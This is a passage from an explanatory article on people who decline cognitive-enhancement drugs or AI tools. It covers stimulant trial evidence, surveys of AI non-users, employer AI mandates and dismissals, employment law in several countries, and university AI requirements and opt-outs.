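# Protecting People Who Decline Cognitive Enhancement or AI

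## What does it mean to decline enhancement or AI, and who declines?

Cognitive enhancement is the use of drugs, brain stimulation, implants or other interventions by healthy people to improve thinking, attention, memory or mood. AI integration means regularly using AI to work, learn or make decisions, through an assistant in a browser, an agent that carries out tasks by itself, or a device linked to the brain. Some people want neither. Bioethicists have long argued over whether the spread of enhancing drugs would pressure people who prefer not to use them. Since chatbots reached offices and schools, the same question has come up for AI, with far more people on both sides. The debate also draws on disability rights, the law of conscience and the movement for a right to live offline.

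A decliner is a person who could use an enhancement or AI and chooses not to, such as an accountant whose firm supplies an AI assistant and who knows how to use it but doesn't. People who go without because they lack that choice are not decliners. A freelance translator may want the paid version of an AI assistant but be unable to afford the monthly fee. A student with high blood pressure may want methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin, but have no safe way to take it because it can raise heart rate and blood pressure. A warehouse worker's employer may never have brought in AI tools. Subsidies, a safer drug or wider access would help these three people but not the accountant, whose complaint, if there is one, has to be about how other people respond to a choice.

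Declining can also be partial. In the Associated Press report *‘I don’t need help’*, O'Brien and Sanders (2026) interviewed Thuy Pisone, a contract administrator in Maryland who uses AI every week for mundane tasks but still makes PowerPoint slides by hand, a skill she took time to hone.

### Enhancement and treatment

The definition of enhancement depends on the word "healthy", and philosophers disagree about how to apply it. Erler and Forlini (2020) explain in their encyclopedia entry *Neuroenhancement* that definitions vary in both the methods and the people they cover. Some include education, meditation, caffeine and exercise, while others include only biomedical methods. Some count recovery from a mental disorder as enhancement, while others count only improvement in people without one.

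Maslen, Faulmüller and Savulescu (2014), in *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement*, prefer the broad view, on which a person enhances a capacity by improving it in a way that raises their chances of a good life, however well or badly it worked before. Others set a threshold at the average for the species, or at some agreed normal level. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg draw the line at illness, counting an intervention as enhancement when it improves some part of the mind without correcting an identifiable dysfunction. Maslen and colleagues object that anyone who draws such a line is making a value judgement, and it is hard to see how to avoid one. Doctors prescribe methylphenidate for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and Sambeth, Toth and Blokland (2025), in *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*, report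 that 20 milligrams is both an average prescribed dose and the dose students without a diagnosis usually take. The two groups typically take the same dose of the same drug and differ only in the diagnosis, which depends on someone's decision about how much trouble concentrating amounts to a disorder.

The line between treatment and enhancement is rough but still useful for thinking about refusal. A patient who turns down a medicine can appeal to the rule that treatment needs consent. Hardly anyone disputes that a healthy person may decline the same pill, but people disagree about how that person may then be treated in a job or exam where others have taken it.

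### What there is to decline in late 2026

Healthy people who want to think better mostly turn to methylphenidate, amphetamines and modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that keeps people awake. The measured benefits are small. Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, combined 47 placebo-controlled studies of healthy adults who were not short of sleep. The standardised mean difference between drug and placebo, measured in standard deviations, was 0.12 for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate, while d-amphetamine had no detectable effect. If scores follow a normal curve, these gains would move the average person from the 50th percentile of the placebo group to about the 55th with modafinil and the 58th with methylphenidate. Methylphenidate had larger effects on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). *The Efficacy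 of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer*, which covers 19 trials, found almost the same overall effect for modafinil, 0.10. *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory*, which covers 48 studies, reached a similar conclusion about amphetamine and methylphenidate, and suggests that healthy people may take them more for energy and motivation than for cognition.

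Small gains on laboratory tests may not carry over to an exam or a job. Sambeth and colleagues gave 75 healthy students four short texts to study and tested them the next day with 60 questions. Some took methylphenidate before studying, some took it before the exam, and the rest had a placebo both times. The drug made no significant difference to scores or to the number who passed. Mean grades were 6.4 out of 10 on placebo, 6.6 for students who took the drug before studying and 7.0 for those who took it before the exam. With about 25 students in each group, the trial had only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, so it is evidence against a dramatic benefit but does not rule out a small one.

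In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested something closer to everyday decisions. Participants solved knapsack problems, choosing among items of different weight and value to pack the most value under a weight limit. On methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine or modafinil, they took longer and tried more steps but packed less value than on placebo. Differences between people shrank and even reversed, with above-average performers ending up below average.

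Maslen and colleagues cite a review that found clear gains from modafinil in memory and executive function (roughly, planning and self-control) among sleep-deprived people. So a junior doctor at the end of a night shift might give up more by declining than a rested student would. On present evidence, though, most healthy people who decline these drugs lose little.

Most people do not use cognitive enhancement drugs. Surveys of students collected by Erler and Forlini put use at 2.2% in Germany and 17% in Switzerland, and a review of North American studies found rates from 2.5% to 55%. The Global Drug Survey, an anonymous online questionnaire, recorded a rise from 4.9% in 2015 to 13.7% in 2017, but people who volunteer to answer questions about drugs are probably not typical. Many non-users are also obeying the law. *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs” by UK university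 students* reports that supplying modafinil without a prescription is illegal in the United Kingdom, though possessing it is not.

Brain stimulation is less common in everyday life. Transcranial direct current stimulation sends a weak current through electrodes on the scalp, and hobbyists do it at home. Transcranial magnetic stimulation requires a clinic and bulky, expensive equipment. Some studies report better attention or memory in healthy people, but Erler and Forlini consider the results inconsistent.

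Brain implants are still only for medical use, so people with no health problems can't get one and nobody yet declines them in the strict sense. In March 2026 China approved NEO for people with spinal cord injuries who keep some use of their upper arms. Scientific American's *China just approved its first brain implant for commercial use* describes it as a coin-sized device that rests on the brain's outer membrane and controls a robotic glove. The evidence behind the approval included 32 clinical cases, according to Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026). In the United States, Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced in November 2026 that regulators had cleared a pivotal trial, the late-stage kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports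 that people with the paralysing disease ALS may be eligible, that the company has worked with more than 30 participants so far, and that the implant is still investigational. Musk has talked of one day offering implants to healthy people.

AI is different because more than a billion people use it and many others could easily start. There is also better reason to think that people who go without it are at a disadvantage. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that coding output dropped when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, and recovered only once users found ways around the ban. In Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65% of US employees in organisations that have adopted AI said in May 2026 that it had improved their productivity, though this figure rests on their own impressions.

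### How refusing a pill differs from refusing an assistant

Drugs and implants may serve the same purpose as an AI assistant, but they enter the body and carry medical risks. Maslen and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency advised against prescribing modafinil for several sleep problems because of dangers that included serious skin reactions and psychosis. They also report that almost one in twenty non-medical users of prescription stimulants met the criteria for dependence or abuse. Implants require brain surgery, which can cause infection and scar tissue that weakens the signal. An AI assistant avoids these bodily risks but takes in information about the user and their work, which is reason enough for many people to object to it.

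In principle, AI is easier to stop using than drugs or implants. A dose of methylphenidate peaks within about three hours and then fades, but dependence does not fade with it, and removing an implant requires another operation. Anyone can close an AI assistant in a second, though giving it up permanently is harder for someone whose job or habits have come to depend on it.

Colleagues cannot tell who has taken modafinil, and someone who took nothing cannot easily prove it. AI use on a company account is logged, so an employer can see who uses it and how often. This makes refusing AI far more visible than refusing a pill, and easier to penalise.

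Stimulants and AI assistants also differ in how they affect the user's own abilities. A stimulant, if it works at all, acts on the user's own attention, whereas an assistant does part of the work itself, so the user's skill may stay where it was or weaken from disuse. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a poll of US adults conducted for Elon University in May 2026. Among users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on them for answers, and 51% said they sometimes felt lazy, or felt they were cutting corners, when they used one. These self-assessments are weaker evidence than a test of skill before and after, but they make it easier to understand why someone would refuse AI in order to stay good at something.

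### Who goes without AI, and why

Estimates of how many people don't use AI vary considerably between surveys. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted from 17 to 23 February 2026, 51% said they never use chatbots (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Why don’t people use chatbots?*). The share was 34% among people under 30 and 77% among those aged 65 and over. Three months later, 65% of the adults in Rainie and Anderson's poll said they had used a large language model in the past week. Growth over three months can hardly explain the whole gap, and differences in wording and recruitment probably explain some of it. By their own account, then, between a third and a half of American adults do not use AI.

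Gallup's latest figures, from August 2026, show that 53% of US employees use AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. The other 47% use it less often or never. Not all of them are decliners, since only 49% of employees say their organisation has brought in AI tools. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of people who never use AI professionally fell from 58% in April 2025 to 45% in November 2025.

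The most useful evidence on people who actually decline AI comes from a Gallup study of 23,717 US employees, conducted from 4 to 19 February 2026. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports the reasons given by non-users whose organisations make AI available, which excludes most people who were never offered it. The table compares their answers with those of Pew's non-users and the EU residents in Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*, which covers 2025. The surveys used different wording, so the rows match only loosely.

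| Reason | US adults who never use chatbots (major reason) | US employees who have AI at work and do not use it | EU residents who have not used generative AI (main reason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested, no need, or prefer current way | 60% | 46% | 64% |
| Privacy or security | 54% | 43% | 7% |
| Inaccurate, or no help with the work | 45% | 39% | not reported |
| Ethically opposed | not asked | 43% | not reported |
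| Do not know how, or feel unprepared | 29% | about 20% | 14% |

The drop in the privacy row seems to reflect the different questions people answered. Pew asked people to rate each reason separately, and more than half called privacy a major one. Europeans who named their main reason mostly said they didn't need the tools. Many non-users seem to have a sincere worry about privacy that they would report if asked, but that isn't what keeps them away.

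Fear of losing one's job appears to be less of a reason for avoiding AI, according to O'Brien and Sanders, although they report that 18% of US workers think technology is at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years. But *Why your employees aren't using AI* (Jones, 2026) lists fear of replacement among the reasons non-users gave Gallup.

"Ethically opposed" could cover almost any objection. Written comments in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025) give some idea of what people mean by it, at least among scientists who write code. Of their ethical reasons for not adopting AI, 25 concerned the environment and 24 the conduct of AI companies or the way they train their models. Another 13 expressed general mistrust, five each concerned bad code and professional standards, and two the loss of programming skill. Pew did not include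 religion among its five reasons, and people with religious objections in Gallup's sample might well have chosen "ethically opposed", so these figures don't show how many people refuse AI for religious reasons.

Not everyone who doesn't use AI has refused it. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 Italian speakers in the summer of 2025. Among the 373 who did not use chatbots, about 40% cited a lack of competence as a key obstacle. The respondents were volunteers, and seven in ten were graduates, so the share may differ in the general population. People who deliberately avoid chatbots include both those who see no point in them and those who think using them is wrong. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would change their minds. Elizabeth Bloch, a Louisiana lawyer whom O'Brien and Sanders interviewed, uses ChatGPT to make her letters more diplomatic but distrusts AI for legal research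 because it makes things up. A reliable tool might change her mind. Better accuracy would not obviously persuade the 15 queer artists interviewed for *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), many of whom object to generative AI itself. Only one of them lived mainly from art, a game designer who never used AI and strongly disliked it, and whose principled refusal therefore had an income at stake. The interviewers recruited through Reddit and Twitter and do not claim that the group is representative.

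Conversely, some people who object to AI use it anyway. In Kemp's figures, 25% of employees who use AI only occasionally say they are ethically opposed to it. The survey cannot show whether they use it under pressure.

An accountant who chooses not to use an AI assistant may be acting on conscience, doubting its accuracy or preferring the old way of working. All three count as declining, and all three may put a person at a disadvantage with an employer, a school, a public office or a rival who uses the technology. The question is what, if anything, others owe people who decline. Perhaps they should simply accept the disadvantage, as people accept the consequences of many other free choices. Or perhaps others should take on some of the burden by providing an alternative route, adjusting the job or prohibiting penalties.

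## What happens at work to people who do not use AI?

A few employers have dismissed people for not taking up AI, and several large firms now consider AI use when deciding promotions. The best-known dismissals happened at Coinbase, the biggest cryptocurrency exchange based in the United States. *Coinbase CEO urged engineers to use AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports the account that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, gave on a podcast. The company had bought licences for two AI coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and Armstrong heard that it might take several quarters to get every engineer started. He posted a message asking them all to set the tools up by the end of the week, and called a Saturday meeting for anyone who hadn't. Armstrong said that some had a good reason, such as having just returned from a trip, and that those who didn't were fired.

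Armstrong told the engineers that they did not have to use the tools every day until the company had done some training, so someone who disliked AI could have installed the assistant and left it alone. Coinbase was therefore punishing people for ignoring a direct request from the chief executive, whatever they thought of AI. Quiroz-Gutierrez does not say how many engineers were dismissed, and Armstrong's remarks do not make clear whether any of them had objected to AI or had simply missed the point of the message. Coinbase's layoff of 14% of its staff in May 2026 looks like a separate matter, since according to Fortune (2026) Armstrong argued then that fewer layers of management would make the company more efficient.

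*This CEO laid off nearly 80% of his staff* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes how Eric Vaughan, who runs the business-software company IgniteTech, decided in early 2023 that AI had brought every technology company to a turning point. He allowed staff to work only on AI projects on Mondays, even in sales. The company paid for tools and classes and put 20% of its payroll into the effort. Some people flatly refused, technical staff more often than marketing and sales staff, and by early 2024 IgniteTech had replaced nearly 80% of its workforce.

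Fortune reviewed headcount figures that support the claim that 80% of staff were replaced, but the explanation that they resisted AI is Vaughan's, and the figure is too large to be a count of people who refused to use it. Vaughan had concluded that he needed people who already believed in AI. He recruited "AI innovation specialists" for every department and put every division under a chief AI officer, so some of those who left may have been unconvinced or slow, or had no place in the new structure. Vaughan points to a profit margin of nearly 75% in 2024, before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, but a company that has just replaced most of its staff may have a high margin for many reasons. He told Fortune that he did not recommend the same course to others. However, *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he said he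 would start by replacing the people who resisted if he did it over again.

### AI use in performance reviews

Other employers have kept their staff and changed how they assess them. In February 2026 the consulting company Accenture told its associate directors and senior managers that it would consider only regular users of its AI tools for leadership posts. Burleigh (2026) reports in *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* that the company had begun to monitor weekly log-ins. Accenture says it needs the latest tools to serve its clients well. The rule exempts staff in 12 European countries, people working on US federal contracts and some joint ventures. KPMG, which already tracked how staff used tools such as Microsoft Copilot, is assessing in their 2026 reviews whether they have met the firm's AI goals. Ring, Amazon's home-security business, asks everyone who applies for promotion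 to explain how they use AI.

Meta has made "AI-driven impact" a core expectation of its employees, and eWeek's *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews* (2026) describes the policy as fully active by February. The careers site Built In reports that Microsoft asks employees to quantify their AI use in reviews and that Google has begun to consider it too.

Some of these rules would be harder than others for someone who declines AI to meet. Employees at Meta and Ring have to describe something they achieved with AI, which is hard to do without using it. Accenture's log-in count is easier to meet, since an unwilling manager could open the tool every week and do nothing with it.

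*When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical-device company that gave about 5,000 staff outside production an internal AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everybody to make 200 queries a month, with a formal warning for a first failure and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for people who kept failing. The rule brought in new users, with 31.2% of staff trying the assistant for the first time in April. But 12% of users submitted exactly 200 queries, activity surged before each monthly deadline, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

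In July headquarters halved the target. Local branches applied the change at different times, so the researchers could compare employees on the new target with those still on the old one in the same month. The lower target cut queries by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the fall. Monthly sales rose by 7% among sales staff, the only group whose individual output the researchers could see. Gong and colleagues conclude that mandates can get people to try a tool but can also get them to fake usage. People who object to AI itself can't meet a quota with a few minutes of junk queries each day, as people who merely see no use for it can, so they pay the fine.

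American employers have set quotas too. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on companies that require staff to use a set number of tokens, the units of text AI companies use to measure usage. Arvind Karunakaran, who studies management at Stanford, told the Post that mandates may raise productivity at first, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and start using AI just to meet the requirement.

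### Are non-users more likely to lose their jobs?

Gallup has the broadest evidence, at least in the United States, that people who do not use AI are more likely to be laid off. *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, by James and Pendell, compares people who were unemployed because of a layoff with people in work in the first quarter of 2026. Among the laid-off, 62% used AI once a year or less, compared with 50% of the employed. The difference remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff.

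The gap in layoff risk was widest in technology. Gallup's statistical model put the probability of a layoff at about 6% for technology workers who used AI at least monthly and 18% for those who used it less, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Tech workers who don’t embrace AI face triple the layoff risk*. Across all industries, the probability was about 3% for users and 5% for non-users. The survey covered more than 23,000 workers, but only 660 were out of work after a layoff. James and Pendell report that 13% of the laid-off workers came from technology, which would be roughly 85 people, so the exact size of the threefold difference is unreliable.

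A bigger problem with reading the result as a penalty for refusal is that Gallup sorted people by how often they used AI, and most people who don't use it haven't refused it. In another Gallup survey of employees who did not use AI at work, 44% said the main reason was that they did not believe it could help with their work, 16% had no access to it, and only 11% cited resistance to changing how they do their job. If a software company closed a team that maintained an old product and never had much use for AI, those layoffs would raise the rate for non-users even though nobody had declined to use it. Gallup's adjustment for industry would not correct for this, because the difference is between teams in the same industry. Fully remote workers were also overrepresented, at 25% of the laid-off and 13% of the employed, and Gallup does not list remote work among the factors it adjusted for.

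The comparison also misses people who lost a job and found another, since someone laid off in 2025 and back at work by February 2026 counts as employed. If AI users find new jobs faster, perhaps because employers ask for AI skills, non-users would be overrepresented among the unemployed even if companies had laid off both groups at the same rate. Non-users would still be at a disadvantage, but in hiring rather than in layoffs.

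When Gallup asked laid-off people to explain in their own words why they had lost their jobs, only 1% named AI or automation as the main cause. Most cited reasons such as restructuring and cost-cutting. James and Pendell note that AI may have influenced these decisions without anyone telling the workers. They also say that differences in skill, role or something unmeasured may explain the gap between regular AI users and other workers. Jim Harter, Gallup's chief scientist for workplace research, suggested that regular users may get more done, or that employers may be monitoring how often people prompt a chatbot, which he thinks is a mistake.

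An accountant who produces as much as colleagues but loses the job over a low prompt count has a much better complaint than one who loses it because colleagues with AI finish twice as many accounts. The second accountant has lost the job over output, as a slow worker always might. Gallup's data can't separate the two cases.

*Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job* (Angelo, 2026) reports a survey that asked executives directly about employees who refuse to use AI. In it, 60% of executives said they were considering cutting employees who refuse to adopt AI, and 77% said they would not consider people for promotion or leadership roles if they refuse to become proficient in it. Executives who are considering dismissals may not carry them out. The survey was also commissioned by Writer, which ran it with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Writer sells AI agents to businesses,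 so it gains when workers and managers believe that resisting its product is dangerous.

The survey's other headline, that 29% of employees admit to sabotaging their company's AI plans, has a more basic fault. Its definition of sabotage includes using unapproved AI tools and entering company information into public ones, and people who do these things are using AI, not declining it. The same survey found that "super-users" were about three times as likely as slow adopters to have had both a promotion and a pay rise in the past year. Ambitious people may well both seek promotion and take up new tools, so this figure would be weak evidence that AI use helps careers even if the survey's sponsor were neutral.

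### The penalty for using AI

People who use AI at work also face social penalties. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments and concludes that AI can make people more productive but brings such penalties. An earlier presentation, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), describes three of the studies. In one, employees expected others to see them as lazier, less competent and less diligent if they got help from AI than if they got help elsewhere. In another, evaluators did rate AI users worse on all three traits than people who had other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users at a lower rate.

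The penalty for using AI persists even when the work is of the same quality. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked 1,026 engineers to review identical code, varying only the description of how its author had written it. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower, and marked down women and older workers more severely. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* reports that people are less inclined to help a colleague who works with AI.

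Experiments with supervisors found a larger effect. Tangermann (2026), in *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?*, reports that supervisors had a 68% chance of trusting an employee's report if the employee had not used AI, and a 24% chance if the employee had. The supervisors were not judging the report's quality. Tangermann writes that this trust penalty persists in workplaces that encourage AI, whereas Dolan (2026), in *Six studies reveal the trust penalty of using AI on the job*, writes that it harms careers unless company policy explicitly encourages AI use. If Dolan is right, the penalty should be weakest at companies that encourage AI use, like Accenture, and employees there who decline AI would get little credit for working without it.

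Workers use AI less when they expect to be judged for it. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025), 450 American freelancers sorted images with the help of AI recommendations, hoping that a good assessment would win them a second, better-paid job. For some workers the assessor saw only their accuracy, and for others the assessor also saw how often they had changed an answer to match the AI. Workers in the second group switched to the AI's answer in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and their accuracy was lower (76.4% compared with 79.1%), even though they had been told that the assessor would be looking only for accuracy. Their caution was reasonable, because when some of them later acted as assessors, with their own pay depending on picking accurate workers, they penalised three extra uses of the AI's advice slightly more than one wrong answer.

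These experiments show that declining AI has some value on the job, since a person who works unaided may look more diligent and some managers will trust the work more. But most of the studies measure first impressions of strangers, whereas performance reviews cover the same people year after year. The hiring result also suggests that the penalty for using AI comes mainly from evaluators who don't use it, so I expect that penalty to fade as more managers become users. Meanwhile, rules that reward AI use are recent and spreading.

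### How far behind does a non-user fall?

Both kinds of penalty would be easier to judge if it were clear how much more an AI user gets done. Some of the best measurements come from programmers. In early 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave 16 experienced open-source developers 246 real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI. In a second round, which began in August 2025 and was reported in February 2026, returning developers were about 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, although in both groups the margin of error included no effect.

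METR believed the true gain was probably larger, because the tasks on which AI helped most were likely to be missing. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. Programmers willing to work without AI half the time, as such an experiment requires, are getting hard to find. The tools have improved greatly since that round began, so a programmer who declines them at the end of 2026 is probably further behind than either figure suggests.

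In other occupations, the size of the gap depends heavily on the task. Almog's freelancers lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy by using the AI's advice somewhat less, and someone who ignored it would presumably have lost more. At the Chinese medical-device company, according to Gong and colleagues, a salesperson could prepare for a hospital visit in about 10 minutes with the assistant, compared with 40 to 60 minutes by manual search. Yet sales there rose when the company demanded less use. An employee can gain a lot from AI on a few tasks and nothing from being made to use it on the rest, so someone who declines it loses only the gains on those few tasks. Writer's super-users say they save nearly nine hours a week, against two for slow adopters, but these figures are self-reported and come from a company that sells the tools.

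### Can an employer dismiss someone for refusing to use AI?

In most of the United States, an employer can legally fire someone for refusing to use AI. Employment is "at will" by default in every state except Montana, which means an employer can dismiss someone at any time, without notice, for any reason or none, as long as the law doesn't forbid the reason. Refusing to use a coding assistant is not a forbidden reason, so Armstrong did not need to show that the engineers he fired were less productive or that a week was a fair deadline.

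The exceptions depend on who the employee is and why they refuse. Union contracts usually require just cause for dismissal, and many public employees have similar protection. Federal labour law protects workers who act together over their conditions, so a group that jointly protests against an AI rule has stronger protection than one person who quietly ignores it. Religious objectors can ask for an accommodation, and *As bosses push workers to use AI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a University of Kentucky administrator who did so successfully. Health may matter too. Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026) reports a New Jersey lawsuit by Glennis Von Sander-Timinski, who alleges that Sutherland Healthcare Solutions fired her after she objected to software that photographed her through her webcam about 160 times a day. Her doctor cited anxiety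 and lupus flare-ups. These are allegations, and they concern surveillance rather than the use of an AI assistant. Someone who simply prefers to work without AI has no comparable argument.

Employers in Canada can generally dismiss someone without cause, but they have to give notice or pay in its place. For a long-serving employee whose contract sets no limit, that pay can exceed a year's salary. Dismissal without notice or pay requires just cause, which can include deliberately disobeying a reasonable and lawful instruction. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *McKinley v. BC Tel* (2001) that the sanction must be proportionate to the misconduct, so one missed deadline for installing software would probably not be enough. A court might decide differently if the employee kept refusing after training and clear warnings, particularly if the tool protected other people's safety. In banking, telecommunications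 and other federally regulated industries, most non-managers with a year's service have stronger protection. Their employer needs a just reason to dismiss them even if it pays notice, and an adjudicator can order it to take them back.

A Canadian employee can also treat a drastic change to the job as a dismissal and claim notice pay. Turning a translator into a lower-paid checker of machine translations might count as such a change, but giving an accountant an AI assistant probably would not.

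German law restricts employers more. After six months, in workplaces with more than ten employees, an employer can dismiss someone only for reasons of conduct, capacity to do the work or the needs of the business. For misconduct, it must normally give a warning first. Where staff have elected a works council, the employer also needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance, such as a system that logs each person's AI use. Rules of this kind may explain why Accenture left 12 European countries out of its promotion policy. They give German employees who decline AI time and some bargaining power, but no right to refuse. An employer can ordinarily decide which tools its staff use, and an employee who still refuses after a warning may lose the job.

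## Can students and parents refuse enhancement or AI?

Erler (2020), in *Neuroenhancement, Coercion, and Neo-Luddism*, notes that the pressure on students to take stimulants comes indirectly, from the pursuit of good grades, since nobody requires them to take anything. He cites a study of Australian students' attitudes by Brad Partridge and colleagues (2013) and one by Cynthia Forlini and Eric Racine (2009), which asked university students, parents of students and healthcare providers about using methylphenidate for studying. All three groups saw it as a personal choice but described tremendous social pressure to succeed. Studies like these show that some students feel pushed towards the drugs, but they are too small to show how many.

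Erler points out that a widespread false belief that stimulants raise grades would be enough to create this pressure, and that the natural remedy would be an information campaign. Universities could truthfully tell students that the measured benefits are small.

### Duke's rule on study drugs

In 2011 Duke University added the unauthorised use of prescription medication to improve academic performance to its definition of cheating. Students with a prescription for ADHD can still take their medicine. The rule protects students who abstain by restricting other students' use. A student who doesn't want to take Adderall doesn't have to request anything or give reasons, and if the rule works, fewer classmates will have taken it.

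Duke's approach fits a common objection to these drugs, that their results are unfair. In *Why is Cognitive Enhancement Deemed Unacceptable?*, Faber, Savulescu and Douglas tested whether people reject enhancement drugs because they think the results are unfair, undeserved or hollow. Only perceived unfairness predicted rejection, and it explained about 36% of the variation between people.

*Cognitive Enhancement in Education* presents two arguments relevant to such a rule. Goodman argues that enhancement is cheating only where binding rules aim to give everyone an equal chance of winning, as in a competitive exam or a class graded on a curve. On this view, Duke's rule makes most sense for ranked assessment and least when a student takes a pill to understand a book better. The neuroscientist Martha Farah argues that banning safe enhancements to protect abstainers from indirect coercion would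 infringe freedom at least as much as the coercion does. Her argument depends on the drugs being safe, but prescription stimulants carry a risk of dependence.

The law professor Henry Greely has suggested the opposite policy, in which universities would give every exam-taker free access to enhancers. That would help students who want the drugs but can't afford them. Abstainers would be worse off, because more of their classmates would take the drugs.

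Duke's rule is hard to enforce because nobody tests students for stimulants before exams. US law already prohibits possessing these drugs without a prescription, so the rule mainly adds an academic penalty and makes clear that the university does not expect students to use them.

### Universities that require AI

Many universities treat AI the same way by default. Ohio State University's *AI Fluency* FAQ tells students not to use generative AI for coursework unless the instructor has authorised it. But Ohio State also expects every undergraduate from the Class of 2029 onwards to graduate able to use AI in their field. No university has a similar expectation about stimulants.

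Ohio State University's AI requirement is looser than the headline of Nolan (2025), *Ohio State University is requiring every student to use AI in class*, suggests. Instructors decide whether to use AI in their courses, and the university's *AI Fluency for Students* explains that some courses will deliberately leave it out. First-year students take a seminar with three modules on AI, and each college plans how its students will meet the remaining requirements.

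A student who objects to using AI could meet several of the six learning outcomes without using a chatbot, for example by explaining what a large language model is or assessing AI's environmental effects. However, one outcome is to use AI tools to accomplish specific goals in the student's field. Ohio State's answers give instructors wide latitude to leave AI out but describe no exemption for students.

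Purdue University introduced an AI competency graduation requirement for students who entered in autumn 2026. According to *Purdue’s AI competency graduation requirement begins in every undergraduate degree program*, 22 courses of one to four credit hours satisfy it, and the university revised more than 300 plans of study to make room. Purdue says the aim is to teach critical thinking, including when AI is the wrong tool, rather than how to operate particular products. Someone who avoids AI might welcome that approach, but students in the food science course also develop and present AI-enabled solutions, and the announcement does not mention an opt-out.

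These requirements affect a minority of students who would rather not use AI. In a July 2025 poll, about 85% of US undergraduates used AI for coursework, and more than half of those users had mixed feelings about it (cited in Michigan Public, 2026). In a Gallup-Lumina survey of nearly 4,000 students, 13% had never used AI for coursework (cited in *The Students Who Won't Use AI*).

### What happens to students who ask for an alternative

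At most universities, whether students can refuse AI depends on the instructor. In *Use it or lose it* (Delta Collegian, 2025), a student at San Joaquin Delta College in California described refusing to use ChatGPT in an online political science course. Every worksheet had at least one question that required students to ask ChatGPT something, usually to compare its answer with their own. The student objected to AI's effects on workers and the environment, and asked to use classmates' ChatGPT answers for the comparison instead. The instructor replied that AI was part of the future and that no accommodation was possible. The student then offered to skip those questions if an A was still possible, and to drop the course if not. The instructor removed the student. Delta had no policy on the matter, and a dean did not say what rule allowed the removal.

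This is only one side's account, but if it is accurate, the refusal is hard to defend, because students learn nearly the same lesson from comparing their own answer with a classmate's ChatGPT output as from comparing it with output they generated themselves.

Other students never ask to opt out. A columnist for The Tiger, Clemson University's student newspaper, had to talk to ChatGPT and the companion chatbot site character.ai for an assignment on adolescent problems. The columnist admitted going along with such requirements because it wasn't clear how to refuse.

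George Washington University advises its instructors to identify the skill that an AI assignment is meant to teach and offer an equitable way to learn it without AI. For example, if classmates ask AI to critique their drafts, a student could take theirs to the writing centre instead. In March, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, an association of college writing teachers, affirmed in its *2026 Resolutions* (2026) that writing students and their instructors may refuse to use generative AI in class or to open an account. The resolution also recommends alternative assignments that don't cut the student off from class discussion, but it is not binding on any university.

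*Another CCCC, Another Rejection of AI* (2026), a blog post by an instructor who builds AI into assignments, objects that a right to opt out of AI in any course would create chaos for teachers. The objection is strongest where AI is the subject of the course, because students can't learn to evaluate a tool's output without having any. It is weaker where AI is only a means of teaching something else, but someone still has to find time to prepare a second version of each assignment, and many writing instructors are part-time and poorly paid.

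Students may also want to stop instructors from using AI on their work. Ohio Wesleyan University tells staff who are considering grading papers with AI to respect students' intellectual property and let them opt out. This request is easier to grant because the instructor can grade the paper without AI.

### Do students learn less without AI?

The best experiments have found that AI can help or harm learning, depending on what it does. A student who refuses AI that helps loses a benefit that a writing centre may not replace, but one who refuses AI that harms learning may be better off.

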